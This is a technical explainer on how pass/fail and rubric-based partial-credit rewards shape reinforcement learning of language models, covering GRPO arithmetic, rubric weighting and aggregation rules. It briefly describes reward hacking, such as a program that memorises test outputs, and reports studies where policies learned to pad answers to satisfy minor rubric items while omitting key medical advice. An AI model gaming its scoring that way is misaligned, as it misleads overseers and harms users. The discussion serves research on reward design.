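# Rubric-based partial credit versus pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

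## How a score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in training a language model. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it on example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and developers use the scores to adjust the model. The model gets only this score, with no example to imitate, so the scoring method matters a great deal. A pass/fail, or binary, reward gives 1 to an answer that meets every requirement and 0 to any other. Partial credit gives a score between 0 and 1 to an answer that meets some of the requirements.

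At the start of 2025, the choice between partial credit and pass/fail rewards affected only a small part of training. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 5% as many processor hours as its pre-training. For Beam, an October 2026 model from the company Reflection, the figure was above 170%, and the run involved more than 100 million answers.

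### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a language model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Four unit tests check the function. Each is a short program that runs the function on a known input and compares the output with the correct one. The first test uses a sorted list of odd length, and the second uses a sorted list of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. The third uses an unsorted list of odd length, and the fourth uses an empty list, for which the function should return nothing instead of crashing.

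The model under training is called the policy, and each complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so four rollouts for the same prompt will usually be four different programs. Suppose all four crash on the empty list. Program A is otherwise correct and passes three tests. Program B sorts the list but always returns a single element, so it also fails on the even-length list and passes two. Program C averages correctly but never sorts, and it also passes two. Program D neither sorts nor averages, and it passes one.

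A binary reward gives all four programs 0. A pass-rate reward gives each program partial credit equal to the fraction of unit tests it passes, so they score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

The usual way to turn such numbers into a change in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

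Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on the subject, puts the effect briefly: a positive advantage reinforces an answer, a negative one suppresses it, and zero produces no update.

For every token in a rollout, the training software calculates how to change each of the model's parameters to make that token more likely in that position. It multiplies these changes by the rollout's advantage, averages the results over the rollouts, and adjusts the parameters by a small step in the resulting direction. GRPO also uses clipping, a method from PPO that stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if program A does well, training reinforces the line that sorts the list and the line that crashes on an empty list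 equally. Only comparison over many rollouts can distinguish the useful line from the faulty one.

Now the arithmetic. Suppose first that one program in a group of four passes every test and the others fail, under a binary reward. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75; divided by four, that gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful program gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (The example in Hugging Face's online course implies dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which would make these +1.5 and −0.5. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

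With a binary reward, the advantages depend only on p, the share of rollouts that succeed. A success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives these expressions for an idealised case in which sound reasoning always leads to the right answer and unsound reasoning never does. A rare success therefore gets a large advantage. If one answer in sixteen is correct, it gets about +3.87, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26.

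Programs A to D, by contrast, all receive a binary reward of 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same would happen with four perfect programs, since GRPO uses only differences within the group. Some training recipes discard these groups. For example, the variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer.

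With a pass-rate reward, the same four programs produce a training signal. Their scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.177, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes A more likely and D less likely, and leaves B and C alone. But A is still wrong, and reinforcing it might either move the model towards a correct median function or entrench a habit of ignoring empty lists. The advantage is the same in both cases. Much of the argument over partial credit is about which of the two happens in practice.

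Dividing by the standard deviation also means that GRPO scales any spread in rewards to a standard size. Rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51 would give the same +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.02 between best and worst moves the model as much as a gap of 0.5. This is useful if the small gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if it is noise in the scoring, the model trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real difference.

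### What assigns the score

A verifier determines, during training, whether an answer meets a check. It may be a program, such as the test runner for the median function, or a judge model, which is a second language model given the prompt, the answer and marking instructions. For example, a judge model might be asked whether a reply to a patient recommends seeing a doctor, and it returns yes or no. Judge models can also give an overall mark, such as 7 out of 10, without a list of things to check.

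When a program checks the model's output, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the common definition, in which the reward is either 0 or 1 and comes from comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against a test suite. Under that definition, every verifiable reward is also pass/fail, which is one reason people treat the two as a single property.

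A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted and written for one prompt, against which the verifier scores an answer. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The criteria include naming exactly five artefacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and using engaging language. A program could probably count the artefacts but could do little to assess the language, so rubrics normally come with a judge model. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that the criteria be explicit, organised, separable and independently checkable. They consider a single overall mark a forerunner of the rubric, but not quite a rubric.

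A score can be graded or pass/fail, and either a program or a judge model can assign it. All four combinations exist.

| | A program assigns the score | A judge model assigns the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass/fail** | 1 if the median function passes all four tests, otherwise 0 | 1 if the judge finds that a written explanation agrees with a reference answer, otherwise 0 |
| **Graded** | 0.75 if the function passes three of the four tests | 0.6 if the judge finds that a medical reply meets three of five equally weighted criteria |

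A rubric doesn't have to produce partial credit. Its criteria are often yes/no questions, and a developer could give a reward of 1 only when every answer is yes, which would put the rubric in the upper right-hand cell of the table. An experiment that compares pass/fail unit tests with a partial-credit rubric scored by a judge changes both the type of reward and the source of the score. If the rubric does worse, the cause may be the partial credit or the judge, and the result alone can't show which.

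Partial credit for a whole answer also differs from a reward for each step of reasoning. Program A's single score of 0.75 applies equally to all its tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and those after it.

### Getting better, and only scoring better

Researchers commonly measure whether training has worked with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is fully correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%. Pass@k gives no partial credit, even if the training reward did, so researchers can use it to compare models trained on different scores.

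Whether RLVR appears to improve a model can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Wen and colleagues describe a dispute that began when researchers noticed that models trained with RLVR often beat their own starting point at k = 1 but fell behind it at large k. One interpretation is that training makes answers the model could already reach more frequent, but loses some of the rarer ones. Wen and colleagues argue instead that the measure is flawed because it credits correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning. When they used another model to check the reasoning as well, a trained model beat its starting point at every k they tried, up to 1,024. That result depends on the checking model, whose reliability they confirmed by hand on a sample. It also concerns mathematics, where a model can plausibly guess a short final answer, and it is less clear that a model could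 pass a suite of software tests by guessing.

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without improving what its designers meant it to measure, and sometimes making that worse. For example, a program that recognises the four test inputs and returns stored outputs gets full marks as a median function but cannot compute a median. A common precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Lambert's lecture describes this penalty as critical when the reward comes from a learned model, but says that developers often reduce or drop it for verifiable rewards, because there is less to exploit when the reward is ground truth. That seems reasonable for a sum with one right answer, but four unit tests check only a sample of what a correct function must do, so they do not automatically deserve the same trust.

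### From preference models to rubrics

Reinforcement learning first became standard for language models with scores based on human preferences. Lambert's online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first trained a model on example answers, then collected people's choices between competing answers and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The score was graded, but nobody had written down the criteria behind it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models are known to latch on to length and formatting and to need large numbers of comparisons.

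Comparisons by people are also expensive. Lambert estimates that each one costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, had a model make the comparisons, guided by written principles. The criteria were now explicit but general, and the output was still a preference between two answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with a checking function where answers can be checked. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, used a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program could check. The gains were modest and mostly confined to those areas. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters,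 went from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. In one trial on GSM8K, adding a preference model's score to the check made results noisier, and *Tulu 3* recommended leaving it out. Average performance still tended to fall when the policy drifted far from its starting point, so over-training on a narrow target remained a risk even with an exact check. DeepSeek R1 made the method famous two months after *Tulu 3*.

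For many tasks, no program can recognise a good answer. Researchers brought rubrics to these tasks from model evaluation, which had taken them from schools, where teachers use them to mark essays. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores replies against detailed criteria that physicians wrote. Gunjal and colleagues turned the same kind of list into a training reward that year. They had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They then sampled 16 answers to each prompt, had a judge model score them against the criteria, and passed the results to GRPO. The algorithm needed no change because it takes one number per answer, whatever its source. In their formulation, pass/fail RLVR is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

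## How a rubric becomes a single number

To turn a rubric's list of verdicts into the single number GRPO needs, a developer has to decide who writes the criteria, how much each one counts, how a judge checks them and how to combine the results. The rule for combining the results can change which of two answers training reinforces.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

Experts can write the criteria, as 262 physicians from 26 specialties did for HealthBench, according to *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). That takes a lot of expert time, so Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, turn a reference answer for each prompt into a checklist. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction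 of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. The resulting rubric treats the formula and the recommendation of about 150 as essential. It treats explaining why the doctor should correct only partially as important, and interpreting one of the blood values as optional. If the reference answer were wrong about the 150, the rubric would reward the wrong dose.

The models labelled every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They also generated numerical weights, but for training Gunjal and colleagues used the labels and set the values by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues phrase it as something a good answer does ("The response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding the mistake adds to the score. The pitfall item in the bicarbonate rubric describes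 the mistake itself, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so it needs a negative weight, which is set at −1. Giving that item +0.9 without rewording it would reward the mistake.

The data don't determine these four values, and in one of their own training comparisons the category labels made little difference. Fixed weights per item also give a topic more influence whenever someone splits it into more checks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, avoids this by having finance experts first set each category's share of the total. Its 129 criteria then divide those shares, with weights from 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation to 0.08% for the right file extension. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as testable, by checking whether they rank the criteria in the same order as a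 panel of experts does.

### Checking each criterion

When the method adds up points, a judge model checks one criterion at a time and returns yes or no. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 items, so scoring 16 answers to one prompt takes about 120 judgments. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging was the slowest stage of a training step in every condition tested.

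Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei project on questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a scoring method for each criterion. If the answer should state a time, for example, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct time, so it can't copy it. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion that a program can't check.

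A judge can also give a continuous score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the logarithm of the judge's probability of saying No from the logarithm of its probability of saying Yes. This keeps information about the judge's confidence, but it also changes how much each criterion counts. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average for those that don't. Suppose the gap is 0.5 for an essential item, because it is hard to assess, and 0.9 for an important one. Their effective weights are then 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the important item counts more than the essential one.

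Rescaling every criterion to the same gap, the obvious fix, made results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, using the true labels to measure the gaps. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This is partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise around it. Capping extreme score differences worked better.

### The weighted sum

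Gunjal and colleagues' main formula, which they call explicit aggregation, is a weighted average of the verdicts. For k criteria,

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. With a single criterion the weight cancels, leaving the binary reward r = c₁. The pass-rate reward fits the formula as well: the four tests of the median function are a rubric of four equally weighted items.

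Suppose a user asks what to do about someone with chest pain. An invented rubric for this question has two essential items, one important item, two optional items and one pitfall. There are two answers to score, one short and one long.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
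| Warns that this may be a heart attack | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that make it more urgent | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions common risk factors | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unsafe advice about medication | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Points out of 4.2** | | | **2.9** | **3.2** |

The short answer scores 2.9/4.2 = 0.69, and the long one, which never mentions calling an ambulance, scores 3.2/4.2 = 0.76. In a group of only these two, GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −1 and the long one +1, so training moves the model towards the long answer.

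This is the compensation problem. Omitting the emergency call loses the answer 1.0 point, but the three minor items add 1.3. Weighting the call above 1.3 could fix this case, but each further optional item that the long answer meets would raise that threshold by 0.3. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* measures the problem with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. It would be 76% here if the experts counted only the two essential items as core.

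Designers of economic and social indices have long faced the same problem of combining several scores into one number. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) classes the weighted average as fully compensatory, because a surplus on any item can offset a deficit on another at a fixed rate. A geometric mean is partially compensatory, because each further drop in a low score takes a larger surplus elsewhere to offset. With a minimum or a veto, the worst item limits the score, however high the other items are.

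### Other rules for the same two answers

A gate is a veto of this kind. Yu and colleagues calculate a weighted sum but set it to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or meets two or more essential items only partly. Under this rule, the short chest-pain answer keeps its 0.69 and the long one drops to 0. The result depends on which items can trigger the veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), another method for questions about images, only a pitfall violation cancels the credit, and avoiding a pitfall adds no points. Neither of our answers commits the violation, so the short one would score 2.0/3.3 = 0.61 and the long one would still score higher, at 2.3/3.3 = 0.70.

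With a gate, all the answers in a group may fail the same essential item on a hard prompt. They then all get 0, and the model learns nothing from their other differences. Requiring every item makes this outcome more likely, and both of our answers fail under that rule.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a compromise called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's combined weight only if the answer meets everything in it. Suppose the two essential items and the pitfall form one group, worth 2.9 points, and the three minor items form another, worth 1.3. The short answer completes only the first group and scores 0.69, while the long answer completes only the second and scores 0.31. Minor items can still earn credit, but a group that contains a serious failure earns nothing, however many minor items the answer meets.

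Another option is to raise the score to a power. *RefineRL* (2026) trains models on competitive programming and squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. Passing the first half of the tests gives 0.25 and passing the second half adds 0.75, so the rule rewards finishing a solution more than starting one. Squaring the two chest-pain scores gives 0.48 and 0.58, and the long answer scores higher under any positive power. In a larger group, a power does change the relative spacing of the scores. Squaring the pass rates of the four median programs changes their advantages from +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to +1.57, −0.17, −0.17 and −1.22, so training mildly discourages the two middle-scoring programs instead of treating them neutrally.

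Yazdani and colleagues replace points with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates a candidate's ability from which questions they got right, not just how many. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with the quality of the answer. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the training software keeps updating it as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable value of z, given the verdicts on all the criteria and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

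This example applies the method to the chest-pain answers, with every discrimination and the prior variance set to 1. The emergency call is the easiest item, with a difficulty of −2. The other essential item and the pitfall each have a difficulty of −1, and the three minor items 0. The short answer then gets −0.47 and the long one +0.13. Item response theory estimates how much a verdict reveals about general quality, not how much harm a failure would do. It also assumes that all the criteria track one underlying quality, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several.

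The method can separate answers that tie under a weighted sum. In one illustration, two answers each meet four of five equally weighted criteria, so a sum gives both 0.80, while the item-response rewards are +1.61 and +1.00. The researchers also prove that, under their model, once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights can extract the most information at every level of quality. In practice, the gains were uneven. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the trained policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. Each condition had only one training run. The estimates can also save money on judging, since judging only the most informative half of the criteria came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging.

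| Rule | Short answer | Long answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.76 | Long |
| Gate on essential items | 0.69 | 0 | Short |
| Every item required | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0.69 | 0.31 | Short |
| Square of the weighted sum | 0.48 | 0.58 | Long |
| Item response theory | −0.47 | +0.13 | Long |

Gunjal and colleagues' alternative, implicit aggregation, has no row because it has no formula. The judge reads the whole rubric with its category labels and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which the training software rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose weights, and a sensible judge might well mark the long answer down heavily for omitting the ambulance. However, the mark doesn't show how the judge weighed the items against each other. Implicit aggregation did somewhat better than the weighted sum in their own training runs.

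### Does the rule matter in training?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on medical prompts by editing answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any training and measuring how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a policy could gain reward by doing both.

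They then trained policies and scored them on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out from training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

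Sorting the same criteria, unchanged, into all-or-nothing groups raised appropriateness to 34.9, and having a judge read the same list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Changing the weights left it at 25.3, and making the answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1. The combining rule therefore explains part of the drop, and verbosity alone explains little of it. But all of these policies stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1, and on science prompts, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. A language model, not a clinician, scored both measures.

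In the same experiments, a ProRubric variant that merged everything into one all-or-nothing item scored 36.9 on appropriateness, but about two thirds of the model's response groups had identical rewards and gave it no training signal. A variant with four levels of credit within each group of criteria scored 36.3, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a hard pass/fail rule. In all the better variants, no criterion earns points on its own.

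*From Structure to Validity* (2026), by contrast, found that with the criteria and verdicts fixed, neither a hierarchy nor a different weighting scheme gave consistent improvements, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. But it studied evaluation, where the answers don't change in response to the score. In training, the policy keeps moving towards whatever the rule rewards, so a loophole that affects few existing answers can come to affect most of the new ones. I expect the combining rule to matter more in training, and the medical results fit that.

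### Normalising the total or each criterion

GRPO normalises the total reward within each group, which removes anything that all the answers to a prompt share. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* adds a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the rubric's length, on the grounds that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5. GRPO would cancel such a bonus if it multiplied every answer's score by the same factor, so the bonus can have an effect only by changing the relative spacing of scores for answers to the same prompt.

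A developer can instead normalise each criterion separately and then add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for this order in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA. If each group has two answers scored on two yes/no criteria, the totals might be 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. Normalising the totals gives −1 and +1 in both groups, even though the better answer met one criterion in the first group and two in the second. Normalising each criterion first gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second. The paper's standard deviation divides by G − 1, where G is the number of answers in a group, so its figures are 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2. A final normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the numbers in a stable range without erasing the difference between groups.

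For the chest-pain answers, the separate method multiplies each criterion's −1 or +1 by its weight. The short answer gets +1.0 for the emergency call and −1.3 for the three minor items, for a total of −0.3, and the long answer gets +0.3. The long answer still wrongly ranks higher, but because the separate method preserves how close the two scores were, the push before the batch step is only 0.3, compared with 1 under GRPO.

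It also gives rare successes more weight, which can upset a rubric's priorities. In a group of 16 answers, an optional item that only one answer meets gives that answer 0.3 × 3.87 = 1.16, while an essential item that half the answers meet gives each of them 1.0. The method helped in Liu and colleagues' tests, which combined two or three broad rewards at a time, such as correctness and length. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy, against 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, against 76.3%. These tests don't show how well the method works with a rubric of 20 items.

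Yu and colleagues also rescale each criterion within the group, but they do it to separate answers whose raw scores are close. When a program scores transcribed text by its similarity to the original, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Rescaling alone would give full marks to the best answer in a group where every answer is poor, so they cap the rescaled score at 0.5 when no answer in the group exceeds a set threshold.

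Normalising rewards does not replace a gate, whether it is done before or after the rewards are added together. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned the easier length reward first, at the expense of correctness, and halving that reward's weight barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. They then added a gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on problems from AIME, a competition for school students, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

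## What theory predicts about graded and pass/fail scores

A combining rule determines which of two answers scores higher, but not whether training should use that graded score or only record whether the answer met every requirement. There are theoretical reasons for each choice, and most depend on how often the policy already succeeds.

### Silent groups

Under a binary reward, a group whose rollouts all fail or all succeed is silent: like the four median programs, it produces no update. Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability q, and the G rollouts in a group are independent samples. All of them succeed with probability q^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G, so

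P(silent) = q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Success rate q | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |

Larger groups help, but only a little on problems the policy rarely solves. At a success rate of 0.01, going from 8 rollouts to 16 doubles the compute needed to generate answers, but only reduces the share of groups with no training signal, because every answer gets the same score, from 92% to 85%.

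The formula applies to a single prompt, and using a success rate averaged over prompts underestimates the share of silent groups. For example, if a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5. The table gives 0.8% silent groups at that rate, but all of this policy's groups are silent.

Partial credit separates many rollouts that pass/fail scoring would tie. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a coding model trained at the data company Surge AI with a reward equal to the fraction of requested checks a rollout passes, or zero if the rollout breaks anything that worked before. When no rollout passes every check, this reward still ranks those that kept existing behaviour intact. The zero for breakage prevents the model from trading old features for new ones.

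How many ties partial credit breaks depends on how the scores are spread. The chance that a group of G rollouts is silent (all scores equal) is the sum of P(s)^G over all possible scores s. Suppose 5% of rollouts score 1, 45% score 0.5 and 50% score 0. A group of eight is then silent 0.6% of the time, compared with 66% under a binary reward. But if the failing 95% all crash before the first test and score 0, the chance is still 66% with partial credit.

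Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured the effect at the investment company Vanguard while training a small model to rewrite search queries. Under a binary score, only 6.5% of groups of eight rollouts had any variation in reward. Combining a retrieval score with a rubric raised this to 44%, a large gain but well short of the paper's argument that a graded reward almost always separates the members of a group. The paper reports that all eight rollouts failed in 18% of groups under the binary reward. If both figures describe the same training data, all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups, so most of the groups without variation came from prompts that were too easy.

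Developers can also reduce silence while keeping pass/fail rewards. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes where the rollouts start. If only one or two of eight succeed, the training software replays the opening of a successful rollout and lets the policy continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed one. It adjusts the length of the opening until about half of the continuations succeed, and trains only on the new tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the ordinary recipe's best score in half the time. The method needs at least one success to copy from, so it still discards groups with none, where partial credit can help most.

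### How much information a score carries

Another argument for partial credit counts bits. An outcome can't convey more information than there was uncertainty about it beforehand. For a pass/fail result with success rate q, the limit in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit at a success rate of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.1 and 0.08 bits at 0.01.

These amounts are tiny compared with those in pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training, while a pass/fail rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit in total. For agents whose rollouts run to a million tokens, it estimates that pre-training provides around a million times as much information per unit of computation.

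*LoRA Without Regret*, by the company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment consistent with this. Researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which at one bit per answer comes to about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the full model. The researchers had predicted this because the add-on had more than enough capacity to store the information the rewards could provide.

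A rubric with ten yes/no criteria raises the limit to 10 bits, which it reaches if the criteria are independent and each is as likely to be met as not. But GRPO receives only the total. An unweighted sum of ten verdicts has 11 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.46 bits, and only if all 11 are equally likely. If the verdicts behave like ten fair coin tosses, totals near five are much more common than totals near zero or ten, and the sum carries about 2.71 bits.

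Weights can preserve more of the information. If the ten criteria have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every combination of verdicts has a different total, so the total preserves all 10 bits. This would be a poor rubric, because the last criterion would outweigh the other nine combined. It also wouldn't show the model which criteria it had met, because the extra precision only changes how much training raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer.

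A partial-credit score stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits of information, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts in its essay that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

The content of a reward's information may matter more than the amount. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is hard to explain by counting bits. Further supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well, even though it provides a signal at every token. The essay proposes that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern something else and act as noise. This assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, which a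 rubric may not do. For example, if the developer mainly cares whether a diagnosis is right, the information added by a criterion about headings is mostly noise.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a related point about people who compare two answers. In its model, the probability that a person prefers one answer is σ(η + βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, η is a default bias, Δ is the true difference in quality and β is how strongly that difference affects the choice. An inattentive person has a β near zero. If there is no bias and Δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, either answer is equally likely to be preferred, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit whatever β is. But the label carries 0.72 bits of information about Δ when β is 3, and only 0.002 when β is 0.1. Likewise, a rubric criterion on which the judge is guessing would make the scores more varied but add almost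 no information about the answers.

### Whether the ranking points towards success

Group normalisation removes part of a graded score before the model learns from it. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the advantages. Much smaller gaps between the rewards can therefore produce the same advantages, as with the median programs.

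Normalizing scores within a group preserves only the order of the rollouts and their relative spacing. An accidental difference of 0.01 hardly matters in a group with large real differences, but it becomes the entire signal in a group with no others. A graded score therefore has the most effect in groups where pass/fail scores would give no signal. Its value there depends on whether the failures it scores higher are the ones worth reinforcing.

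They may not be. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, gives an example from physics olympiad problems. Besides full credit for a correct answer, a graded reward gave 0.1 for putting the answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.2 for a well-formed fraction. On one problem the correct answer was 19.6 newtons, and four rollouts got it wrong:

| Final answer | What earned credit | Reward | Advantage among these four |
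|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | Box, units, fraction | 0.45 | +1.23 |
| 42.0 | Box, fraction | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| 19.8 | Box, units | 0.25 | 0 |
| None | Nothing | 0 | −1.54 |

The answer of 19.8 narrowly misses the 1% tolerance, yet it ranks below two answers that are more than twice the correct value. If these four answers made up a whole group, training would push the model towards answers that are well typeset but badly wrong. With a binary reward, the group would provide no training signal, which is clearly better here.

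The group in Yang's example also contains four correct rollouts, which limit the damage. Normalisation gives every group whose rewards differ a total variance of 1, so any variance used to rank the failures reduces the contrast between failures and successes. In this group, ranking the failures takes up about 9% of the variance. Across the training data, the graded reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of rollouts within a group, and in 87% of those pairs, both answers were wrong.

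Some training recipes, including the one that Zhu and colleagues build on, don't divide by the standard deviation. A group with gaps of 0.01 then has 1/25 of the effect on the model that a group with gaps of 0.25 has. This avoids amplifying accidental differences, but it also gives less weight to small genuine differences.

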